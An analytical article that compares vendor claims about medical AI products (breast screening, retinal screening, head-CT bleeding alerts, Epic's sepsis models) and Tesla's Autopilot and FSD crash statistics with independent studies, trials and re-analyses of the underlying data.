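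The software was better at ruling cancer out. It put 58% of the mammograms in the low-risk group, and only 6% of the cancers were among them. The researchers suggested that radiologists could spend less time on women in this group. They also reported that 99.8% of the women the software cleared under the first rule were free of cancer, but so were about 99.4% of all the women.

The comparison may slightly understate the software's accuracy. A woman whom the radiologist recalled had further tests straight away, and any cancer went into the registry. If the software flagged a scan but the radiologist didn't, nobody followed it up at the time, and a slow-growing tumour could have taken more than a year to be found. The study would then have counted the flag as a false alarm. Stored scans also can't show what happens when radiologists and software work together. A large Swedish trial tested this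 by randomly assigning women to have their scans read with or without software.

### How typical these results are

Most products have never been through a comparison like these, and many have little published evidence of any kind. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed evidence that 100 CE-marked radiology products worked, and found none for 64 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), a group that included van Leeuwen, repeated the survey with 173 products and papers published up to March 2023.

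| | First survey | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Studies that were independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |

The share of products with some evidence nearly doubled in about three years. But the market also grew, so about 59 products still had none, almost as many as before. The independent share of studies fell slightly, so the additional research did not come mainly from independent researchers.

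Fracture software shows the same pattern. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* covered 21 products and found independent peer-reviewed papers for seven of them. Eight of the 18 papers were about products from Gleamer. For most of the other products, the evidence was what the vendor had supplied to obtain certification.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of research methods in the field, found 77 studies that reported results on both the developers' own data and data from another institution. On average, performance was 6% lower on the outside data. The changes ranged from a 44% fall to a 4% improvement, and in 60 of the 77 studies the fall was 10% or less.

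In another review, by Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), 80% of algorithms also did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that "substantially" meant a loss of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports a recent example of a loss this large, in which several models lost an average of 0.12 in AUC on mammograms from two outside sources.

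A typical loss of 6% is much smaller than the differences between products in Sheffield or at the VA. The reviews mostly cover algorithms that researchers built and published, which may not perform like finished products. They also compare each algorithm's accuracy on different datasets, whereas the head-to-head studies compare different companies' software at the cut-offs those companies chose. For a hospital, the choice of product and cut-off may therefore matter more than the typical loss of accuracy on new patients.

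The companies that volunteer for comparisons may not be typical either. Lee and colleagues approached 23 companies, 18 of which did not complete the study. Rudnicka and colleagues approached 25, of which 17 did not take part. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some may not have taken part because they feared poor results, and that those that joined may have developed their software on populations similar to the study's. Both would make the published results better than those for the market as a whole.

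## Medical AI in use: clinic studies, hospital records and a randomised trial

Tests on stored scans end when the software gives its answer. In a clinic, somebody first has to take a usable image, and afterwards a nurse or doctor has to notice the answer, believe it and act on it in time. If the staff would have caught the illness anyway, the software adds little. Roughly:

extra patients helped = ill patients × share the staff would miss × share of those the software flags × share of those flags the staff act on

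A product's sensitivity on stored scans predicts these shares poorly. Software that flags 90% of all ill patients may flag a much smaller share of those the staff miss, because cases that are hard for people are often hard for software too. False alarms also take up time and can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Studies of products in use measure the combined effect of correct flags, missed cases and false alarms.

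### Retinal screening in Thailand

Researchers tested Google's retinal software on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade, but clinics also have to deal with unclear images. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to see how the system worked in practice. Google did the fieldwork itself over eight months, in partnership with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health, according to the company's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

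The clinics could have used help reading the photographs. A nurse assessed each one before sending it to an ophthalmologist for review, and Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they made these assessments. Most felt comfortable judging whether disease was present, but not how severe it was.

The software did not grade some photographs taken in poor lighting, which frustrated the nurses. Slow internet connections delayed screening or forced clinics to reschedule appointments. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* also mentions concern about the time, money and travel that the new process might require of patients.

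A test that uses only gradable images does not count images the software cannot grade. In the comparison on US veterans' photographs, 16% of visits in Seattle produced unreadable images. At that rate, software that catches 95% of disease in readable photographs would identify only about 80% of affected patients, assuming they are no more likely than others to have an unreadable photograph. Patients with unreadable images would need a new photograph or a specialist visit, however accurate the software was.

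Google had little to gain from exaggerating these problems, so its account is credible. The fieldwork did not measure how often the system was right, but a later prospective study in Thailand did. According to *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on that study, the software and the human readers had almost the same specificity, about 95%, judged against a panel of three US retina specialists. The commentary describes the effect on care as more valuable than the accuracy figures, and lists questions the study left open, including whether patients who get a result on the spot are more likely to attend their referral.

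### Bleeding on head CT

Radiologists rarely miss bleeding inside the skull on a CT scan, so software has little room to improve their accuracy. Aidoc sells a program that checks each head scan and alerts a radiologist if it finds signs of bleeding. The radiologist still reads the scan.

Cody Savage and colleagues tested the program at the University of Alabama at Birmingham on nearly 10,000 scans from 2021, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Radiologists had an accuracy of 99.5% without the software and 99.2% with it. Enesco reports in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* that their specificity was 99.8% without it and 99.3% with it. Scans that showed bleeding took an average of 147 minutes to report without the software and 150 minutes with it. Radiologists showed no sign of improvement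 with the software. However, the study did not assign scans at random, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the software made them worse.

The software nevertheless scores well on its own. Aidoc publishes a comparison with a rival product on 1,192 scans from one academic hospital, in which Aidoc's program had a sensitivity of 99.2% and a specificity of 96.8%. The sensitivity may be too high, because radiologists adjudicated the scans on which the two products disagreed, so a bleed that both products missed might not have been counted.

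Those figures could be right and still be compatible with the Alabama result. Suppose 1,000 patients have a head scan and 12% have a bleed, as in Aidoc's sample. Radiologists with 99.5% accuracy would make five mistakes, and software with 96.8% specificity would raise about 28 false alarms. If the radiologists used the software to correct all five mistakes but also accepted five false alarms, their accuracy would not change. The software could help more when the person reading the scan, such as a junior doctor working alone at night, makes more mistakes, but the Alabama study didn't test that.

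Alerts could still be useful if they got urgent scans read sooner. Aidoc's *AI-Driven Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on ED Head CT Improves Radiologist Turnaround* reviewed 14,707 emergency scans from three hospitals and measured the time until a radiologist first opened each scan. The Alabama figures cover the time until the report, and a radiologist may open a scan sooner without finishing the report sooner. The review also compared patients with a new bleed to patients without one, all at hospitals with the software, and staff may hurry the scans of visibly ill patients even without an alert.

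Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, followed Aidoc's program on a much larger scale, covering 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. The software flagged 13,569 of them. But the accuracy figures come from only 200 randomly selected cases, which radiologists reviewed to establish the right answer. Radiologists using Aidoc had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 100% on these cases. Since they all had the software, the figures can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

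In the study, the odds of a false alarm from Aidoc's software were about seven times as high on scans from Philips machines, and nearly four times as high on scans with image artefacts. A hospital with Philips scanners could therefore get many more false alarms than Aidoc's published specificity implies.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that uses those records to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version. It did not need FDA review, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

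Epic's documentation listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At a cut-off within the range Epic suggested, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

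The model was even less useful to the doctors treating these patients. It correctly flagged 843 patients, but 660 of them received antibiotics in time, leaving 183 whom doctors might have treated sooner because of an alert. That is about one for every 38 hospital stays flagged. The researchers' much-quoted figure of 7% is these 183 patients as a share of everyone with sepsis, not just those whom doctors had missed.

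Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap on how Epic had defined sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not consider the company's analysis wrong.

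The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. In a test on past records, that can look like a successful prediction, but it gives the doctor no new information.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their patients, had defined sepsis differently and had chosen a fairly low cut-off, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed at least as many cases. The AUC would still have been 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. Epic added that its customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures, which helps hospitals that already have the software but not the public.

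Results from other hospitals make it unlikely that Michigan was an unusual test site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the outside tests of several Epic models.

| Epic model | AUC according to Epic | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
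| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis average comes from 11 sets of results, the highest of which was 0.72. Epic's deterioration figure almost exactly matched the independent result, which covers seven studies and more than half a million patients. The end-of-life comparison is less fair to Epic, since two of its three studies included only cancer patients. The third, of people aged 65 or over, found an AUC of 0.82, still below Epic's figure.

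In 2022, Epic released a second sepsis model, which hospitals can train further on their own records, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh worked on both this study and the 2021 one. The team chose a cut-off for each health system that would catch 60% of cases.

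| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This time Epic's claim held. The new version scored just below Epic's claimed range at one health system, within it at another and above it at two. It also beat the old version at every site on every measure. But the improvement is smaller than it looks next to the 2021 result, because the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in this test.

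The scores may be higher partly because the test included people who went home from the emergency department, who are usually easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, without showing the scores to staff. The AUC was 0.89 for all 198,494 visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. It ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same scores, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

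The test by Wong and colleagues also left out some patients with sepsis. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of cases. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model detected about 42% of all cases there instead of 60%, though staff may well have recognised some of those patients as ill on arrival.

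Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Michigan's staff would still have to deal with 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours, and may start to ignore alerts after so many false alarms. Silencing repeat alerts reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

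### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported breast screening or Sweden's standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Random assignment should have made the two groups alike in other ways.

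The software, Transpara from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score. Most mammograms were read by one radiologist each, and those with the highest scores by two. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

| Result | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

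Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the two rates, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the specificity. Radiologists using the software thus found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms, and they had less reading to do. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see on a mammogram, sensitivity was 71.1% with the software and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

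The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the software, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with the software and 93 without it. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to show that the software did not make the rate appreciably worse, and it achieved that.

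The sensitivity figures also need care, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Working backwards from these figures, we can estimate that radiologists found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, a difference of 76, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives if they were going to grow, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would not help the women. The trial has not shown how many were of each kind, or whether fewer women will die.

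The randomised trial is still the strongest favourable evidence for any of these medical products, because the researchers assigned the software at random and measured what radiologists achieved with it in a working screening programme. The funding statement in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* lists the Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and the Swedish government, and no company.

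Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested what ScreenPoint had told hospitals about its software more directly than the trial did, by running a version of Transpara on stored mammograms before introducing it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025), the hospital expected, based on the company's benchmarks, that the software would rate more than 90% of detected cancers as elevated risk. The software gave a high-risk score to 73% and an intermediate score to another 19%. The hospital's patients may have been harder to assess than the general population because they included many women who had already had breast cancer.

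Transpara could fall short of that benchmark and still help radiologists in Sweden, because they also read the mammograms it scored as low-risk. Its benefit depended on how well it flagged cancers they would have missed. In New York, it gave a high-risk score to 36% of the cancers that radiologists had missed or that appeared between screenings, half its rate for those they had caught. If the same were true in Sweden and radiologists acted on every such score, interval cancers would fall by about a third. The observed fall of 12% suggests that radiologists did not act on every high-risk score, though the uncertainty is wide and the two groups of women were different.

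The Swedish result applies to one product in one country. Another company's software may be better or worse at spotting the cancers that radiologists miss, since products differed widely on stored scans. In the United States a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so software could improve detection there but would have no second reading to replace. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the trial provides no evidence that software can safely read them alone.

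## Driver assistance: Tesla's crash statistics re-analysed

Nobody has published a trial that randomly assigns drivers to travel with or without driver-assistance software, as the Swedish mammography trial did for women screened with or without software. Claims about the safety of driver assistance therefore rest on counts of crashes and miles, and the company that sells the software usually holds both. Tesla has advertised such figures for about a decade. Outsiders have found flaws in several of them, in one case after suing for the underlying data.

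### The 40% claim

In May 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, running the company's Autopilot software, hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, investigated and found no defect. In January 2017 it added that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the finding on Twitter the same day. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, Tesla repeated it for the next year and a half whenever another of its cars crashed.

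The data behind the figure came from Tesla, although publication by a regulator made the figure seem independent. NHTSA released neither the crash counts nor the mileage. They became public through research for Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The firm, a statistics consultancy in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 and sued in June, having received no decision. In July, NHTSA told the firm that it had refused the request because disclosure would probably harm Tesla's competitive position. The judge was unconvinced by the arguments for secrecy and remarked that NHTSA seemed to have done a simple division. NHTSA handed over its spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request, and by then was already calling its own assessment "cursory". The firm had no financial interest in Tesla or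 its competitors, and nobody paid it for the lawsuit or the analysis.

The totals in the spreadsheet match NHTSA's rates. There were 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed (1.33 per million) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million). The problem is the mileage data. NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage at installation, but Tesla supplied the last odometer reading before it and the first one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had two matching readings, which show the exact mileage at installation.

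| Readings around the installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they match | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the first reading afterwards | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither; NHTSA assumed Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
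| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |

If a car's last mileage reading before Autosteer was installed was 2,000 and its first reading afterwards was 9,000, its owner drove the 7,000 miles in between partly without Autosteer and partly with it. NHTSA left those miles out of both the "before" and "after" mileage, though it could still count a crash that happened during them. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate too high. The same missing distance inflated the "before" rate more, because the cars had far fewer recorded miles before the installation than after it.

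The clearest error is that NHTSA counted 18 crashes before installation for 29,051 cars but no miles. The cars with both readings, in the first two rows of the table, had 68 crashes in 64.7 million miles before installation (1.05 per million) and 109 in 116.1 million miles afterwards (0.94 per million). Counting only these cars reduces the fall in the crash rate from 39% to 11%.

The remaining 8,881 cars have gaps between their mileage readings that total about 58 million miles, 2.6 times the distance NHTSA counted for them before installation. If half of those miles came before Autosteer and half after, the crash rates become 0.73 before and 0.75 after, and the benefit disappears. The even split is only an assumption. If all the missing miles came after installation, the rate fell by 40%, but if they all came before, it rose by about 70%. NHTSA therefore had no good basis for announcing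 either a rise or a fall.

For the 5,714 cars with complete mileage readings, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles. This is still weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. The rise is based on only 96 crashes, so the data would fit a true rise of anywhere from 4% to about 140%. The group also excludes cars destroyed in crashes before Autosteer came out, because they never received the update, but it could include cars destroyed afterwards. This makes the "before" rate too low and the rise too large.

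Quality Control Systems Corp. also pointed out that in its statistical model, cars that had covered more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, when they should have been more likely. The firm suggested that the readings might be inaccurate, or that crashed cars had spent time off the road for repairs. At least one bias favoured Autosteer, since some of the early miles were driven before the cars had features such as automatic emergency braking. Both rates cover all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on.

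### The quarterly safety reports

From the third quarter of 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on, with only active safety features (such as automatic emergency braking) on, and with both off. According to Goodall's *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (2024), these reports were the only national source of crash rates for this kind of software.

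In early January 2023 Tesla revised the whole series. It merged the two categories without Autopilot, changed the past crash rates and removed the old ones from its website. Tesla explained the changes only in a footnote, saying it had found some crashes counted twice, others in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed, and some faulty mileage records. Goodall recovered the old figures from the Internet Archive. The averages below are for the 11 quarters up to March 2021, the period in which both versions exist for every category.

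| Crashes per 100 million miles | Old reports | Revised reports |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on | 27.6 | 27.0 |
| Autopilot off, active safety features on | 48.7 | – |
| Autopilot and active safety features off | 69.7 | – |
| Autopilot off, all driving | – | 71.3 |

The Autopilot rate hardly changed on average, although the rates for some quarters moved up or down by more than 10%. The crash rate for two combined groups has to lie between their separate rates, but Tesla's merged rate was higher than both in eight of the 11 quarters. Corrections to the crash counts could explain a small excess.

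In the first quarter of 2020 the merged rate, 61.3, did lie between the old rates of 44.1 and 64.1. Goodall worked out what mix of driving would produce it. With w as the share of non-Autopilot miles that drivers covered with active safety features on:

w = (61.3 − 64.1) / (44.1 − 64.1) = 0.14

That would mean drivers had these features off for 86% of the distance. But Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive, and a driver who doesn't want it has to turn it off in a menu each time. In an earlier study of cars that came in for servicing, 93% of the front crash-prevention systems were on.

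Goodall considered several explanations, including that Tesla may have its own rule for when active safety features count as "on", or that it may have left out some of the crashes and miles with those features on. He couldn't tell which was right without the crash and mileage counts.

The revision made Autopilot look better. In the old figures, drivers using active safety features without Autopilot crashed 1.8 times as often per mile as drivers using Autopilot. In the revised figures, they crashed 2.6 times as often. Neither ratio adjusts for road type, and until November 2022 drivers used Autopilot almost exclusively on freeways, where crashes are rarer.

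### Ten times safer

Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was ten times safer. The chair of the board repeated the claim at the shareholders' meeting in November, where Musk showed a chart with "85% less crashes", which means driving about seven times as far between crashes. The multiple had dropped from ten to about seven because Tesla had stopped including Autopilot, which was used mostly on highways and had improved the average.

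Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan, a former federal statistician, cut the tenfold figure to about three for Reuters by correcting for the definition of a crash. Tesla counts a "major collision" when an airbag or another restraint deploys, but for the US average it used a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. Tesla defends this choice by saying that tow-away crashes come closest to its own definition, since about 72% of the crashes in the main alternative sample damaged only property.

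But tow trucks often remove cars whose airbags never deployed. The federal data Tesla used also record airbag deployments, so Benedetti counted only crashes with airbag deployments on both sides of the comparison. Two other researchers checked his calculation.

The same mismatch affects Tesla's later figures. Dividing by three to correct for it reduces "seven times" to a little over two. With the same correction, the average US vehicle goes roughly 2 million miles between airbag crashes, not the 660,000 miles Tesla gives for major collisions. A Tesla with its active safety features on and a person driving goes 2.2 million miles, so by this measure it is hardly safer than average. The comparison is slightly unfair to Tesla, because its count also includes crashes in which a restraint other than an airbag deployed alone.

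Tesla also claims about seven times fewer minor collisions than the US average, but this adds little independent evidence. No federal source counts minor collisions the way Tesla does, so the company estimated the US average by multiplying its average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. Any error in the major-collision average therefore carries over into the minor-collision average. Tesla split the US average between highways and other roads in a similar way.

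The threefold figure still compares new cars with old ones. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and US vehicles 12.8, and most manufacturers have added features such as blind-spot monitoring and automatic emergency braking since the older cars were built. Benedetti said his calculation did not show that FSD was three times safer than the average driver. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called Tesla's figures misleading marketing.

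A few of the errors bias the comparison against Tesla. Official records understate how often people crash because many crashes are never reported to the police. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The unreported share is presumably smaller for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

### Teslas with and without the software

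Tesla's best argument is a comparison of its own cars with FSD on and off, which doesn't rely on the national average. The company calls this the "most direct and statistically valid" test because the cars and the system that records their crashes are the same. This removes the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes and most of the difference in age.

FSD shows a much smaller benefit when compared with manually driven cars that have active safety features than when compared with the US average. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives Tesla's US figures as of July 2026. Cars using FSD went 5.5 million miles between major collisions, and manually driven cars with active safety features went 2.2 million, a ratio of 2.5. Tesla was then advertising a ratio of about eight against the US average. For minor collisions, the distances were 1.6 million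 and 717,000 miles, a ratio of 2.2. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor who specialises in automated vehicle safety, made the same calculation for major collisions on highways in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (November 2025) and got 1.8 instead of the advertised 5.9.

Even this comparison has a serious weakness, because drivers decide when to use FSD. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. If they use FSD only for the easy parts of a journey, it will have fewer crashes per mile even if it doesn't make driving safer.

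The mix of roads alone can raise the average distance between crashes by a third, even with the same driver and car. In November 2025, Tesla put the US average at one major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and one every 505,000 miles elsewhere. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that about 36% of FSD miles at the time were off the highway. At Tesla's average crash rates, an ordinary driver with that mix of roads would go about 880,000 miles between major collisions. If the same driver did 64% of the miles off the highway instead, the distance would be about 660,000 miles.

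Tesla publishes separate results for highways and other roads, which deals with part of the problem. But it doesn't clearly explain what it counts as a highway, and some highways are much more dangerous than others. Koopman cites figures from Pennsylvania, where state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times as many deaths per mile as the state's main toll road. Weather and light also affect the comparison. Drivers have reported that FSD switches off in sun glare, leaving them to drive in conditions that are harder for people too.

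Owners who use FSD a lot may also be older, richer or more careful than the rest. Tesla had announced 6.4 billion FSD miles by November 2025, and about 2.9 million US cars could run the software. That averages only about 2,200 miles per car over the life of the feature, so most driving in these cars was evidently manual.

Tesla's rule for assigning crashes also favours FSD. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD drifts towards the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later. Tesla would record a crash under manual driving, which improves FSD's rate and worsens the rate it is compared with. Tesla says the five seconds allow for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take control, but Koopman thinks a surprised driver can need much longer. If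 the longer window added a tenth to FSD's crashes, the ratio of 2.5 would drop to about 2.3. Outsiders can't calculate the real effect because Tesla doesn't publish data on the individual crashes.

Some crashes never reach Tesla's database. The company acknowledges that a poor mobile connection or damage to the car's communication equipment can prevent a report, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. This matters most in comparisons with police records, which don't depend on the car's equipment. In comparisons between Teslas driven with and without driver assistance, the missing crashes should partly cancel out, since a violent crash can destroy the equipment in either case.

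Because drivers choose when to turn the software on, another approach is to count all the crashes of cars that have it, whether or not it was on, and compare them with similar cars that lack it. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance records, did this for Autopilot on the Model S in 2018. Quality Control Systems Corp. reports that owners with Autopilot made 13% fewer collision claims, but that claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property showed no statistically significant difference. The result suggests a modest benefit at most from much older software, and owners who paid for Autopilot may have differed from those who didn't.

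### What companies must report to the government

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required US companies to report certain crashes. For driver assistance, the order covers crashes in which the software was on within 30 seconds of the impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert adds that Tesla probably also has the most miles driven with such software on, so its share of reports does not prove that its cars are worse.

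The crash reports filed under the order cannot settle the question because companies don't have to report how many miles their customers drove with the software or how many vehicles have it. NHTSA treats the reports as an early warning of defects and doesn't adjust them for distance driven. The reports also leave out near misses and traffic violations that don't lead to a crash.

Lambert found that Tesla had blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, and that it also hides the software version and whether the software was meant for that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions. Tesla leaves the city, month, type of road and speed before the crash visible, and Lambert has used such details to match some reports to fatal crashes in the local news.

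The reports do allow a rough check on Tesla's own crash count. Motorhead counted 950 airbag crashes in Tesla's reports for January to September 2026, over two and a half times as many as a year earlier. The only distance figures available are Tesla's totals, which rose from 6.4 billion miles in November 2025 to more than 17 billion kilometres (10.6 billion miles) in the company report that IT之家's *特斯拉2025报告* (2026) covered the following July. At that pace, the total would grow by about 5 billion miles in nine months, which gives roughly one airbag crash every 5 million miles.

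This is close to Tesla's published 5.5 million. The estimate is crude, because some of the crashes involved Autopilot rather than FSD, and because much of the data behind both figures comes from Tesla's own systems. Still, it suggests that Tesla's count of FSD crashes roughly matches what it reports to the government. The larger errors are in the comparisons Tesla makes with its crash figures.

Customers are using FSD much more, and the share of miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. The growth in crashes therefore doesn't show that FSD is getting worse, though Motorhead's title implies that it is.

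In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA in a letter from Markey's office whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the data behind them. They also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla hide so much information, and set a deadline of 6 July for a reply. NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). It does not appear to have published an answer. A month earlier, NHTSA had referred Reuters' questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment.

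### The figures in Europe

Tesla used the same statistics to seek approval for FSD in Europe. In a November 2024 letter to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, Tesla linked to its safety report and said that wider use of the software made roads safer, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW approved FSD in April 2026, after about 18 months of testing. Tesla then showed Swedish officials a slide with the sevenfold claim and another with the claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, according to Landes's *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved*.

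The figure of 32,000 lives is a projection. Tesla assumed that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. Its November 2025 safety report gave no separate rate of fatal crashes with FSD.

The Dutch approval also relied on RDW's own road and track tests. RDW concluded that FSD can improve road safety if drivers use it correctly. But such tests can't measure how often rare crashes happen, and RDW has not published a crash-rate analysis. An official at the Swedish Transport Agency said that regulators "look beyond headline figures", according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels non-profit, wanted Tesla to give its data to a university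 for verification.

Tesla also sent regulators a study of driving in Europe, which it later published and described as key evidence for the Dutch approval. The study compares driving by Tesla's professional drivers using FSD with driving by ordinary owners. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the professionals drove too few miles to compare crash rates. Tesla instead compared other behaviour, including hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and failing to signal.

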